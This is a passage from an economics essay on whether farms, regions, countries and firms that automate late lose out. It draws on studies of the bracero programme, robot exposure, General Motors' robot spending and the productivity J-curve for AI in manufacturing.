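This evidence is not conclusive, because a farmer ruined in 1933 had few other jobs to go to. He may have stayed on the land for another ten years and then left for a factory, which would make it look as if good wages had drawn him away. An older paper by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service also treats farmers' opportunities outside farming as central to how much disruption new technology causes.

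Often falling farm income and better-paid factory work can't be separated as causes, even for one family. The wheat farmers whose income the treadmill cut from $20,000 to $10,000 would now accept a $15,000 factory job that they would have turned down before the price of wheat fell. They would have left for a $25,000 job even if the price hadn't fallen. Without any job offer, they would have stayed on the farm and been poor.

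The Horse Association of America, which opposed tractors, blamed them for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. It argued that farmers who had once bred their own horses and grown their own feed now had to buy machines and fuel. Olmstead and Rhode consider this cost modest, because tractors accounted for only about 6 percent of farmers' spending on production and living in 1955. But a tractor bought on credit just before crop prices collapsed could have been a much heavier burden in 1921.

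### When the pickers could no longer come

At the end of 1964, the United States ended an agreement that had brought in Mexican farm workers, known as braceros. Government policy, rather than machines, therefore removed these workers. In its last decade or so, the programme supplied up to almost half a million seasonal workers a year. President Kennedy and others said it held down the pay of American farm workers and took their jobs.

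Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used archival records to count the braceros who had worked in each state. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up about a third of the seasonal workforce in the late 1950s. Other states had few or none. If losing the braceros raised wages, farm pay should have risen faster in the six states after 1964.

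Farm wages in the states that lost the most bracero workers rose no faster than elsewhere, and the number of American seasonal workers there did not clearly increase. Clemens and colleagues' model implies that wages in a typical high-bracero state would rise by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing, and by about 3 percent if they could buy more of their usual equipment but not change their methods or crops. The estimates are precise enough to reject both predictions.

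Illegal workers don't seem to have filled the gap. Mexican records show that almost all the braceros went home in 1964, and the number of Mexicans the Border Patrol caught barely rose over the next few years.

Tomato growers replaced the braceros with machines. A mechanical harvester had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount a worker could harvest, but few growers had bought it. California grew most of the country's tomatoes and relied heavily on braceros, and its growers adopted the harvester very rapidly as soon as the braceros were gone. Growers in Ohio, who had hardly used braceros, could also have bought the harvester, but mechanisation there did not rise as sharply.

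In Clemens and colleagues' model, wages can stay flat when growers lose workers, because growers can use more machines instead of raising pay. As long as some growers pick by hand and others by machine, the two methods must cost about the same, or everyone would choose the cheaper one. If the loss of workers starts to push wages up, some growers switch from hand-picking to machines and need fewer workers, which brings wages back down.

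This matters for the treadmill because California tomato growers could have bought a labour-saving harvester for several years, but most didn't. Competition from the few who used it didn't force the others to follow. They switched when the government removed the labour that had made hand-picking profitable. A grower who had waited until 1965 could still buy the harvester, and tomato production in the affected states fell only modestly and briefly relative to production elsewhere.

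Cotton growers had mechanised earlier, mostly while braceros were still coming. Machines harvested 8 percent of upland cotton in 1950 and 78 percent in 1964. Clemens and colleagues nevertheless find that mechanisation increased more in the states that lost more workers. They find the same for sugar beet, where machines for thinning and weeding were only partly established, but their data on those machines include only one year after the bracero programme ended.

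Growers without a usable machine did much worse. In the states that had depended on braceros, production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell far behind production elsewhere and stayed behind. These growers hadn't mechanised because nobody had built them a machine. They lost ground because they lost a source of labour that growers in other states had never relied on.

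Clemens and colleagues measured crops, wages and workers but did not follow individual farms, so their data don't show whether lettuce growers closed or planted something else on the same land. They also note that their results don't rule out other explanations for the flat wages. Still, the contrast between California and Ohio is strong evidence that scarce labour can make farmers mechanise within a season or two, even when competition from a rival who uses machines has not made them do so for years.

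### Milking robots and self-steering tractors

A milking robot takes over a whole task from people. The cow walks into a stall, where the machine cleans her, attaches the cups and records her milk. The first commercial system started work in the Netherlands in 1992. Cows milked by robots produced only 6 percent of US milk in 2021, according to *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026).

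American dairy farms have become fewer and larger, but robots can't have caused much of this while so little of the milk came from robotic milking. They don't particularly suit the biggest farms either, and the typical robot belongs to a medium-sized farm. McFadden and Raff report that the most common herd size among robot users is 50 to 149 cows. McFadden told AgInfo's *Precision Dairy* that adoption is most concentrated among herds of about 150 to 499. Both can be true if there are more farms in the smaller class.

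McFadden and Raff estimate that milking robots raise a dairy farm's net returns (dairy income minus operating costs and overheads) by 13 percent. They used five national surveys between 2000 and 2021 and tried to correct for the fact that adopters were younger and better educated and had larger farms and newer barns. The USDA Economic Research Service puts the same gain at $3.15 per hundredweight (100 pounds) of milk. That would be about $76,000 a year for a farm that sells 24,000 hundredweight, roughly the output of a hundred cows.

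These two numbers are hard to reconcile. If $3.15 is 13 percent of net returns, a farm without robots would already keep about $24 per hundredweight after costs, which is at least as much as milk usually sells for. One of the figures probably uses a different base, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Dairy farms without robots could get much of the same benefit from simpler equipment. McFadden and Raff found that farms using at least two other kinds of precision technology, such as computerised milking systems and selective breeding, also had net returns 13 percent higher than farms that used none. Farms with computerised feeding and similar systems already produced about half of the country's milk, so a farmer without a robot is not necessarily behind in technology.

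Milking robots in 2021 were still at the first step of the treadmill. Adopters earned more, but they produced too little of the milk to lower its price, so they did not yet put much pressure on other farms. If robots come to milk most cows, the adopters' gain should shrink and farms without robots should start to lose money. A study of adopters' profits can't show whether many farms would close as a result.

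Labour seems to be a stronger motive than rivalry. The US Department of Agriculture found that 77 percent of farms with robotic milking gave saving labour time as a reason for adopting it, according to a trade article, Informa Markets' *USDA*. *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming* (Peña-Lévano, Burney and colleagues, 2025) discusses automation together with labour constraints in the two largest dairy states, which produce a third of US milk.

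Guidance systems that steer a tractor by satellite have spread much further. Farmers used automatic steering on 5.3 percent of corn acres in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016, according to the broadcaster KFGO's report on *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* (McFadden, Njuki and Griffin, 2023). By 2023, 52 percent of midsize farms and 70 percent of large crop farms had it (USDA Economic Research Service, *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*).

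Most American farms, though, use no precision technology. The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22 percent of farmers in 2025 had used a precision practice in the past year, such as satellite guidance, drones, electronic tags or robotic milking, down from 27 percent in 2023. The fall may not be real, because the share dropped from 27 to 9 percent in New Jersey and from 31 to 12 percent in Tennessee, and farmers are unlikely to have scrapped that much equipment in two years.

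The overall figure is low partly because any place that sells $1,000 worth of farm products a year counts as a farm. This includes people with a few cattle and a job in town, who have no use for a self-steering tractor. The farms that grow most of the crops have automated much more than the average farm.

There is no obvious sign that farms are disappearing faster where fewer of them use precision practices. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of farms fell by 0.2 percent in Iowa, where 42 percent of farms used these practices in 2025, and by 0.4 percent in Kentucky, where 13 percent did. It fell by 3.5 percent in Michigan, where 36 percent used them. This is a weak test because two years is a short period, the states grow different things, and a Kentucky farmer may be competing with one in Iowa. A small farm can also lose most of its commercial business and still sell the $1,000 worth of products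 needed to be counted as a farm.

### How farmers without the machine hold on

Family labour lets small farms wait longer to mechanise. Olmstead and Rhode draw on the Russian economist A. V. Chayanov, who studied peasant farms where outside help was hard to hire. A family has to feed its members whether or not they are busy, so an extra hour of their work costs the farm almost nothing. The cost jumps once the family can't do all the work and has to hire someone. So a family with forty acres may be right to keep its horses, while a farm that would otherwise need two hired men buys a tractor.

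This protection may last only one generation. The farmer in the treadmill example might accept $10,000 a year because he is sixty and likes the work. His daughter, who can earn twice as much elsewhere, probably won't. The farm then closes when he retires, perhaps twenty years after the machine that made it unprofitable came into use.

A job off the farm can keep a loss-making farm going for longer. If a household grows 3,000 bushels and loses $1 on each, a teacher's salary can easily cover the $3,000. The farm still counts as surviving in the statistics, but the family has already moved most of its working time into another occupation, which is closer to partly leaving farming than to competing successfully.

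Hiring a contractor gives farmers the use of a machine when their farms are too small to justify buying one. If a machine pays only above 100 acres, for example, three farmers with 40 acres each can share one. This was common with early tractors. Between 1905 and 1909, contract work made up about 44 percent of the ploughing that petrol tractors did in the western United States and Canada. Between 1915 and 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for other farms. Owners with small farms were especially likely to offer this work, because it helped to pay for the machine.

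By 1940, roughly a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal. Olmstead and Rhode think many of them probably hired tractor services from neighbours. A census of machinery would count these farmers as laggards even though tractors were ploughing their fields. They needed access to a tractor at the right time of year. Owning one still helps with timing, since a contractor can't plough every farm on the first dry day of spring.

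Subsidies can shield farmers from the treadmill's fall in prices. Suppose the government pays the difference whenever wheat sells for less than $5 a bushel. The farmer with the old method, whose costs are $5, breaks even again. But the adopter, whose costs are $4, also receives $5, so he earns $1 a bushel for as long as the policy lasts. He can use that money to outbid his neighbour for land. The subsidy therefore protects a laggard who owns his fields better than one who has to renew a lease.

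"Deficiency payments" made up for prices below the cost of production. IATP, an American institute that campaigns on farm policy, argues that farmers passed most of this money on to companies selling seed, fertiliser, veterinary medicine and machinery. If so, payments meant to relieve the pressure on farmers also financed the next round of technology. IATP opposes this system and makes the point as part of its case against it, but it is right that a guaranteed price gives farmers good reason to produce more.

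A production quota keeps the price up by limiting how much each farm may sell. If the price stays at $5, the old method still breaks even, and the quota stops adopters from taking their neighbours' share of the market. The effect depends on whether farmers can trade their quotas. If they can, an adopter who saves $1 a bushel would pay almost that much each year for the right to sell another bushel, so the laggard does better by renting out his quota than by using it. He still leaves farming, but with an income rather than the losses he would have had without quotas.

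Farmers can also avoid having to sell at the common price by producing something that the machine can't produce well. California's harvester was too rough for delicate tomatoes sold fresh, which made up about a fifth of production, so growers who supplied them did not have to compete with machine-picked fruit. Organic food, farmhouse cheese or direct sales to nearby customers can have a similar effect if buyers pay enough extra. A farmer with costs of $5 needs a $1 premium over the $4 market price to break even, and he needs it on everything he sells. The premium will shrink if too many of his neighbours do the same.

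## Do regions and countries that automate late lose their industry?

A region can't go out of business as a farm can, but it can lose an industry. The best evidence that automation elsewhere causes such losses comes from parts of Mexico that exported to the United States. In other places that fell behind, slow automation was at most one cause among several, and some of the places that mechanised first fell behind later.

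### What a region can do that a firm can't

A region that is less productive than its rivals at everything it makes still has something to sell, whereas a firm in that position will eventually close. Suppose two countries, North and South, both make tables and grow vegetables, and North automates. A table now takes 2 hours of work in North and 6 in South, and a crate of vegetables takes 4 hours in North and 5 in South. South is less productive at both, but North still does better to make tables and buy its vegetables from South. If one table trades for one crate, North gets a crate for 2 hours' work instead of 4, and South gets a table for 5 hours' work instead of 6.

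Wages have to adjust for this to happen. South's vegetables are cheaper than North's only if its hourly wage is below 80 percent of North's (4 ÷ 5), and its tables are cheaper only if its wage is below a third of North's (2 ÷ 6). If the wage is between those two levels, South sells vegetables and has no furniture industry.

If South has its own currency, a fall in the exchange rate can lower its wages relative to North's within weeks. A region such as Ohio or Saxony shares a currency with its main rivals, so its pay has to fall relative to theirs without help from the exchange rate, which takes years because people resist pay cuts. In the meantime, people without work may move away, and if that continues, it is the closest a region comes to exiting the market as a firm does.

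South may still end up poorer than before. If it used to export tables to North, it has lost those customers and may earn less from vegetables than it did from tables. The example also assumes that cabinetmakers can become vegetable growers, which would be hard for a 55-year-old.

### Regions exposed to robots

American industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In a paper published in 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this lowered the share of people in work in the average commuting zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. The fall in employment is equal to about six jobs per robot. These local effects are somewhat larger than those they first estimated in 2017. For the country as a whole, they calculate a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper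 goods and from the profits.

The study doesn't compare regions that automated with regions that didn't, so it doesn't show that a region is better off without robots. The data on robots are national, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. They multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots per worker that the industry had added, and summed the results. To filter out causes specific to the United States, they used robot adoption in European industries.

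Suppose a fifth of a town's jobs are in carmaking, the car industry adds 50 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry adds any. The town's exposure is then 10 robots per thousand workers, even if workers at its own car plant still weld everything by hand. A town with low exposure usually has it because its jobs are in hospitals, hotels or farms, where robots had few uses, rather than because its employers automated late.

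*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014 and found no fall in total employment. In its simplest comparison, a district at the 75th percentile of robot exposure gained about 100 more full-time jobs over the twenty years than one at the 25th percentile, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Factories lost jobs, though the effect was about half as large as in the United States. Local services, especially those that sell to other businesses, gained as many jobs as factories lost.

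Most of the change fell on young people, who started their careers in services when they might otherwise have gone into a factory. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role, but those who had to leave lost a lot of income.

Dauth and colleagues found that factory job losses were concentrated in districts with weaker unions, which may help explain why Germany did better than the United States. Exports may be another reason. The most exposed districts include Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen and Audi build cars for customers worldwide. If robots helped German carmakers take sales from foreign rivals, some of the losses occurred in towns in other countries, and comparing German districts with one another would not reveal them.

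Like the American study, this one assumes that an industry adopts robots at the same rate everywhere in the country, so neither shows what happens to a car town whose plant does not automate while plants elsewhere do.

### Regions whose customers bought robots

*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) examines whether robots in one place take industry from another by studying Mexico, where many factories assemble goods for American companies. Faber assigned the robots added by each American industry to Mexican areas according to where that industry's export jobs were in 1990, adjusting for how easily its work could move abroad. He used robot purchases in countries other than the United States and Mexico as an outside source of variation in adoption.

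Between 1990 and 2015, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less in a Mexican area with average exposure to American robots than it would have with none. Across Mexico, this amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs. Machine operators with little schooling lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting factories fell to a similar degree, which is consistent with American companies bringing assembly work home or no longer sending it abroad.

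Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, confirm the effect on exports but not the overall loss of jobs. They estimate that one more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase between 2004 and 2014, lowers the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. According to Faber, they found fewer manufacturing jobs in areas that specialised in tasks robots can do, but no fall in total employment. The two studies cover different years and measure exposure to robots differently. Faber uses the industries that areas had before robots spread, while Artuc and colleagues use those of the early 2000s.

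Evidence from other countries is mixed. Faber cites a study of Brazil by Stemmler, who found that foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment there by cutting exports of finished goods. But he also cites an earlier comparison of many countries by Artuc and co-authors, who found that rich countries that adopted more robots generally imported more from developing ones, although the United States was an exception. Imports may have risen because factories that produce more need more parts.

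The Mexican areas lost work to robots, but they might not have kept it even if they had bought robots too. Cheap labour had brought the factories to Mexico, and robots make cheap labour less valuable in either country. Faber points out that a company can also save on transport by putting its robots near its customers. Installation and maintenance add 40 to 150 percent to a robot's purchase price, and the specialists who do this work are easier to find in the United States.

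Some work that companies bring home by using robots doesn't stay there. Faber's example of work returning is the German sportswear company Adidas, which opened two largely robotic shoe factories in Germany and the United States. They employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical Asian shoe factory. In 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both.

### The Rust Belt and the early steam districts

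The Rust Belt, the heavy manufacturing region around the Great Lakes, did worse after the Second World War than any other part of the United States. *Labor Market Conflict and the Decline of the Rust Belt* (Alder, Lagakos and Ohanian, 2023) attributes half of the fall in its share of US manufacturing jobs to hostile relations between unions and managers. Strikes and high wages discouraged companies from investing, so productivity grew slowly and jobs and workers moved to other regions.

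Unions can discourage investment because the cost of equipment is sunk once a company has bought it. Suppose a steelworks could spend $100 million on equipment that will earn $130 million over its life. Once the company has paid for the equipment, the union can threaten to strike unless workers get $50 million of those earnings in higher pay. Conceding leaves the company with $80 million, which is better than an idle plant but less than it spent. A company that expects this won't buy the equipment, even though both sides could have gained from it.

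In an earlier version, *Competitive Pressure and the Decline of the Rust Belt*, the same economists more broadly blamed a lack of competition, both among producers and in the labour market. Producers without serious rivals could pass the cost of high wages on to their customers and had little reason to modernise. Another version, *Competition and Productivity Growth in the Rust Belt* (2017), documents that wages in the region were much higher than elsewhere between 1950 and 1980, while productivity in its main industries grew slowly.

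If Alder and colleagues are right, weak competition can harm a region more than strong competition, because it lets a whole industry fall behind before any firm loses much business. But the estimate of one half comes from a model of the economy, so it depends on how well the model describes what would have happened otherwise. The model is also about investment and productivity in general rather than automation, and a steelworks can fall behind in both even if it has enough robots.

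Imports from China can't explain the early decline, since the region lost most ground before the 1980s, but they did hurt American manufacturing later. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* attributes about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to these imports.

Industrialising early did not give French departments a lasting income advantage. *Flowers of Evil?* (Franck and Galor, 2021) compares departments by how many steam engines they had around the 1840s. Those with more engines were richer well into the twentieth century, but by its end they were poorer than departments that had industrialised less. Steam engines brought the factory system and its machines, though they are not automation in the strict sense.

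Departments may have bought more engines because they were already rich, so Franck and Galor used distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town where a steam engine first went into commercial use in France, to isolate the engines' effect. They attribute the reversal to education. The early factories mostly needed unskilled workers, which gave families less reason to keep children at school, and later industries that needed skilled workers went elsewhere. The north also suffered badly in two world wars and lost its coal mines, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to schooling.

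American counties with little water power also gained from adopting steam power early. The records that show this stop in 1880, so they can't show whether the gain later disappeared, as the French advantage did after roughly a century.

### Adopting late and using little

A country can lag by getting a technology late or by using little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both for 25 technologies over the past two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. Poor countries used to get new technologies many decades after rich ones, and that delay has become much shorter. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use the technologies they have has widened.

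Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two changes account for most of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. In their model, long delays in adopting technology widened the gap mainly in the nineteenth century, and limited use after adoption widened it mainly in the twentieth.

A constant delay in adopting new technology lowers a country's income but not its growth rate. Suppose new technology raises incomes in the leading countries by 2 percent a year, and another country adopts everything ten years late but then uses it just as much. Its income stays about 18 percent below theirs. If the country instead uses each new technology less fully than the last, it falls further behind every year, even if it got its first machines early.

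All of this can happen without anyone being outcompeted. A country where few farmers have tractors is poor because its farmers produce little, and it would be poor even if no other country sold food.

### Who installs robots now

China installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' press release for its latest yearly report. The table also gives robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers, from the federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The last column gives approximate shares of world manufacturing value added in 2023, based on World Bank data.

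| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world installations | Robots per 10,000 factory workers | Share of world manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% | 193 | 28% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 6% | 323 | 17% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 6% | 452 | 5% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% | 1,066 | 3% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 4% | 469 | 5% |

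China installs by far the most new robots, but it ranks last of the five, and nineteenth in the world, in robots per worker. South Korea has more than five times as many robots per worker as China but about a tenth of China's share of world manufacturing.

Robot density figures depend heavily on how statisticians count workers. In 2024 the federation ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers. The new figure of 193 uses employment data from China's economic census, which presumably includes many more people. South Korea's density also dropped, from 1,220 in a June release by the International Federation of Robotics (2026) to 1,066 in November. Korean factories are unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of their robots, so this drop probably also reflects a change in the data.

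China's share of world manufacturing grew mostly while its factories had few robots for their size, so the timing doesn't fit the idea that robots won it that share. The federation reports that China's robot density rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, which means it was only about 78 in 2020. By then China already made more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value, up from less than a tenth in 2000. Equitable Growth links the surge in Chinese exports to the permanent normal trade status that the United States granted China in 2000 and to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

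Growth in manufacturing can also lead to more robots, because a company that builds a new factory has to equip it. Brazilian carmakers installed more than three times as many robots in 2025 as the year before. The federation says this was most likely because Chinese car companies were investing there. A table of robots and factories would make it look as if the robots had attracted the car companies.

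Other causes can raise both robot use and industrial growth. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) quotes Jane Heffner, the federation's president, who credits the modernisation of Chinese industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. But the Chinese government has also given manufacturers cheap credit, land and infrastructure, which would have helped them grow with or without robots. In South Korea, Japan and Germany, an ageing workforce gives factories a reason to automate even when they aren't gaining customers.

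Robots may still help China keep its factories as wages rise and its workforce shrinks. The 2025 figures can't show whether they will, because most of the robots are too new.

North American demand for robots is growing quickly but remains far below China's. Manufacturers in the United States and Canada ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 24.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to data from the trade body Association for Advancing Automation, published in American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026). China installs that many in about eleven days. Orders from car parts makers rose 90 percent, while those from food and consumer goods companies fell 24 percent.

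The association attributes the rise to growing factory output. Companies also cite rising costs and a shortage of workers, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ρομπότ* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on the Financial Times. A partner at the consultancy McKinsey says in the article that most American manufacturers are trying to get more out of their existing plants instead of building new ones, and spending on factory construction has fallen since 2025. So these orders may let existing factories produce more with the workers they can find, but they don't show that robots are bringing industry back to the United States.

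### How governments argue from falling behind

Governments often describe their countries as if they were firms that might lose their customers. China's State Council argued in its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, that no country had become strong without strong manufacturing. It warned that China was caught between advanced economies, which were bringing factories home, and poorer countries with lower wages. To respond, it relied heavily on making factories smarter and more automated. The plan for 2026 to 2030 goes further and puts robotics at the centre of the industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

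The European Commission similarly argued in its *Competitiveness Compass* (2025) that Europe had failed to keep pace with other major economies for two decades because its productivity grew too slowly. It proposed a plan for robotics and measures to spread AI through industry. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House said the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the winner would set AI standards and gain economically and militarily. It also called for investment in robotics and advanced manufacturing.

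The economist Paul Krugman objected to the idea that countries compete as companies do in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994). Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost purely rivals, he argued, but countries are also one another's customers and suppliers, and a country's standard of living depends mainly on its own productivity. By this reasoning, the European Commission is right to worry about slow productivity growth, but comparing Europe with China and the United States adds little, because slow growth would be bad for Europe even if they were doing no better.

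Krugman's objection is weaker when two countries export the same goods to the same buyers, as Germany and China increasingly do with cars. The objection also doesn't address military power. A country that has stopped making ships or drones may be able to buy them more cheaply abroad, but it can't count on doing so in a war with its supplier.

Firms don't seem to share their governments' concern, at least within Europe. Baumann and colleagues found that companies planned to invest more in AI when they came to expect more investment by peers at home, but not when they came to expect more by peers abroad. A government that wants its factories to respond to foreign automation may therefore have to pay them to.

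Whether a country appears to be falling behind also depends on the measure. European Union countries installed 11 percent fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024 (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Yet the EU has 240 robots per 10,000 factory workers, up about 35 percent in five years and still more than China's 193. In June 2026, the International Federation of Robotics estimated that China was installing about ten times as many robots a year as the United States. Part of that gap exists because China has far more factory workers, and it still has fewer robots per factory worker than the United States.

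## Does automating first pay, for robots and for AI?

Firms that automate early don't always gain an advantage. General Motors spent heavily on robots in the 1980s and still lost ground to Toyota. American manufacturers that adopted AI early seem to have become less productive at first. It is harder to tell whether firms without AI are losing customers, because the largest studies of AI's returns follow the people and firms that use it.

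### General Motors and the Fremont plant

General Motors turned to robots in the early 1980s to cut labour costs and catch up with foreign carmakers. "Automation came along just in time to save us," said Roger Smith, soon to be its chief executive, in 1980, according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) reports that the company spent over $45 billion on buying other companies and on automation between 1980 and 1985, more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda.

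One of the new factories opened at Hamtramck, in Detroit, in 1985. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* reports that the car industry analyst Maryann Keller saw painting robots spray each other, the line stand still for hours while technicians looked for software faults, and computers send body parts to the wrong cars. The plant manager recalled that production improved once the plant removed the technology that didn't work. Between 1986 and 1991 the plant cut faults per car by 73 percent, which he credited mainly to involving employees. IndustryWeek was giving the plant an award, so it had a reason to tell a story of recovery, but its account of the early failures is unflattering.

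General Motors' factory in Fremont, California, improved without a wave of new robots. It had been one of the company's least productive plants, with absenteeism often above 20 percent and a backlog of more than 1,000 grievances. General Motors closed it, then reopened it two years later as a joint venture with Toyota called NUMMI. Almost all the assembly workers had worked at the old plant. They returned to a conventional assembly line, according to *Point/Counterpoint* in MIT Sloan Management Review. The change was in how Toyota managed the work. Each job now had a precise standard method, which workers helped to write and improve.

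The reopened Fremont plant was comparable to Toyota's factories in Japan in productivity and quality. In 1986, John Krafcik of MIT began comparing Fremont, before and after the change, with a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). Even after adjustments to make the comparison fair, Framingham needed nearly twice as many hours per car as Takaoka. If the reopened Fremont plant matched Toyota's Japanese plants, it needed little more than half as many hours per car as Framingham. It also had fewer mistakes to correct than the old Fremont plant. According to *Faster Better Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*, repairs to finished cars took up 12 percent of the floor space at the old plant and 7 percent under the joint venture.

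These comparisons show how much General Motors could gain from better management, but they don't measure the effect of its robots. Framingham was not among the new plants that Assembly Magazine lists as part of the company's building programme. A proper test would compare the high-tech plants with similar plants that General Motors did not upgrade.

General Motors also had less to save from assembly robots than its spending suggests. Helper and Henderson cite an estimate that direct labour, including pensions and health care for retired workers, made up only 10 percent of the company's costs, and bought-in parts 70 percent. On those figures, replacing a third of this labour with robots would have cut the cost of a car by about 3 percent, even if the robots had been free. The estimate comes from a 2008 study, and labour's share may have been higher in the 1980s, but probably not by enough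 for robots to let General Motors catch up with a rival that needed half the hours.

General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, when its share of the US market was less than half its 1980 level. Helper and Henderson blame poor design, poor quality and low productivity more than high wages. The company was outcompeted, but that can't have been because it was slow to buy machines.

General Motors tried to copy its joint venture with Toyota. Helper and Henderson quote a consultant's story about a manager whose bosses ordered him to photograph every square inch of the Fremont plant and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew he couldn't photograph good relations between workers and managers. General Motors took more than two decades to imitate Toyota's methods consistently.

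### How machines can preserve a bad process

Suppose car doors often arrive slightly bent. A worker who fits them by hand will notice, push them into place, and perhaps tell the person who made them. A robot repeats its programmed movement and fits the bent doors badly. The factory can add a second robot to correct the first one's mistakes, but then it has two machines that depend on doors being bent. If someone later learns to make straight doors, the factory must reprogram or scrap both.

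Long chains of machines also have a problem with breakdowns, because a reliability that is high enough for one machine can be too low for a whole factory. Suppose a line has 100 robots, each works 99 percent of the time, and any one that stops will stop the whole line. If they fail independently, the line runs only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). To keep it running 90 percent of the time, each robot has to work 99.9 percent of the time.

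Car factories can keep stocks of half-finished cars between stages so that one breakdown doesn't stop everything. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, explain why Toyota kept these stocks small. Large stocks hide faults, because nobody has to deal with a bad part today if there are a hundred good ones waiting. With small stocks, every fault disrupts production immediately, so someone has to find the cause. This "lean" system only works if workers have the skill and motivation to find it.

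MacDuffie and Krafcik studied 62 car assembly plants around the world and found that lean plants needed far fewer hours per car and produced fewer defects than traditional mass-production plants. Mass producers tended to leave a machine as it was once it was running, and used even flexible robots as if they could do only one job. In lean plants, workers often helped install new equipment and kept adjusting it afterwards, which Japanese plants called "giving wisdom to the machine". Many lean plants had cut the time to change a stamping press's dies from several hours to under ten minutes, often with little new investment.

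Whether a robot is a good purchase could therefore depend on which carmaker buys it. Comparing plants can't fully prove this, because companies that manage their workers well may also do other things well. But this difference between companies would explain why General Motors gained so little from its spending.

Tesla had similar trouble in 2018 with the Model 3, the car meant to bring it into the mass market. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Tesla confirmed that problems with automation had held up production. The paper also mentions Klarna, a Swedish payments company that replaced many employees with AI chatbots and then had to hire people back because the quality was poor. Both companies survived, and Tesla went on to sell the Model 3 in large numbers, which suggests that a company with enough money and patient customers can automate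 too much, undo some of it and still succeed.

Failures like these also attract more attention than robots that work. French and Spanish manufacturers with robots grew faster on average than those without, even if the robots explain only part of their growth.

### The productivity J-curve

Even a good machine can make a firm less productive for a while. In the productivity J-curve, measured productivity falls after adoption and later rises, so its graph looks roughly like the letter J.

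Suppose 100 workers make 100 tables a day. The owner buys a new system, and ten of the workers spend a year setting it up and reorganising the workshop instead of making tables. Output falls to 90 tables a day. Some of this loss exists only in the statistics, because the ten workers are improving the workshop, which is valuable but isn't counted as output. When they return to making tables, the workshop produces 105 a day. It lost 10 tables a day for a year and now gains 5, so it will take two more years to break even, provided it didn't run out of money in the first year.

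McElheran and colleagues used US Census Bureau surveys and records to study whether AI has this effect. One dataset covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021, and another follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. The AI predated chatbots and AI agents, and was mostly software that learns to make predictions or recognise images, for example to spot faulty products or work out when a machine will need repair.

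In the 2021 data, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital a plant uses. This gap appeared only after McElheran and colleagues accounted for the plants' capital. In the second set of data, they compared each firm with itself five years earlier and found a loss of about 2 percent. This comparison is more convincing because it removes lasting differences between firms, such as better managers.

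Their third estimate is a loss of 44 percent, which applies to the roughly 3 percent of plants that probably used more AI only because they happened to have the expertise. To isolate these plants, McElheran and colleagues used a survey question about what prevented or delayed the use of AI. Plants that didn't name a lack of expertise used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, but their output per worker was about 6 percent lower. If AI explains that whole gap, then a full standard deviation of AI must reduce output per worker by about twelve times as much.

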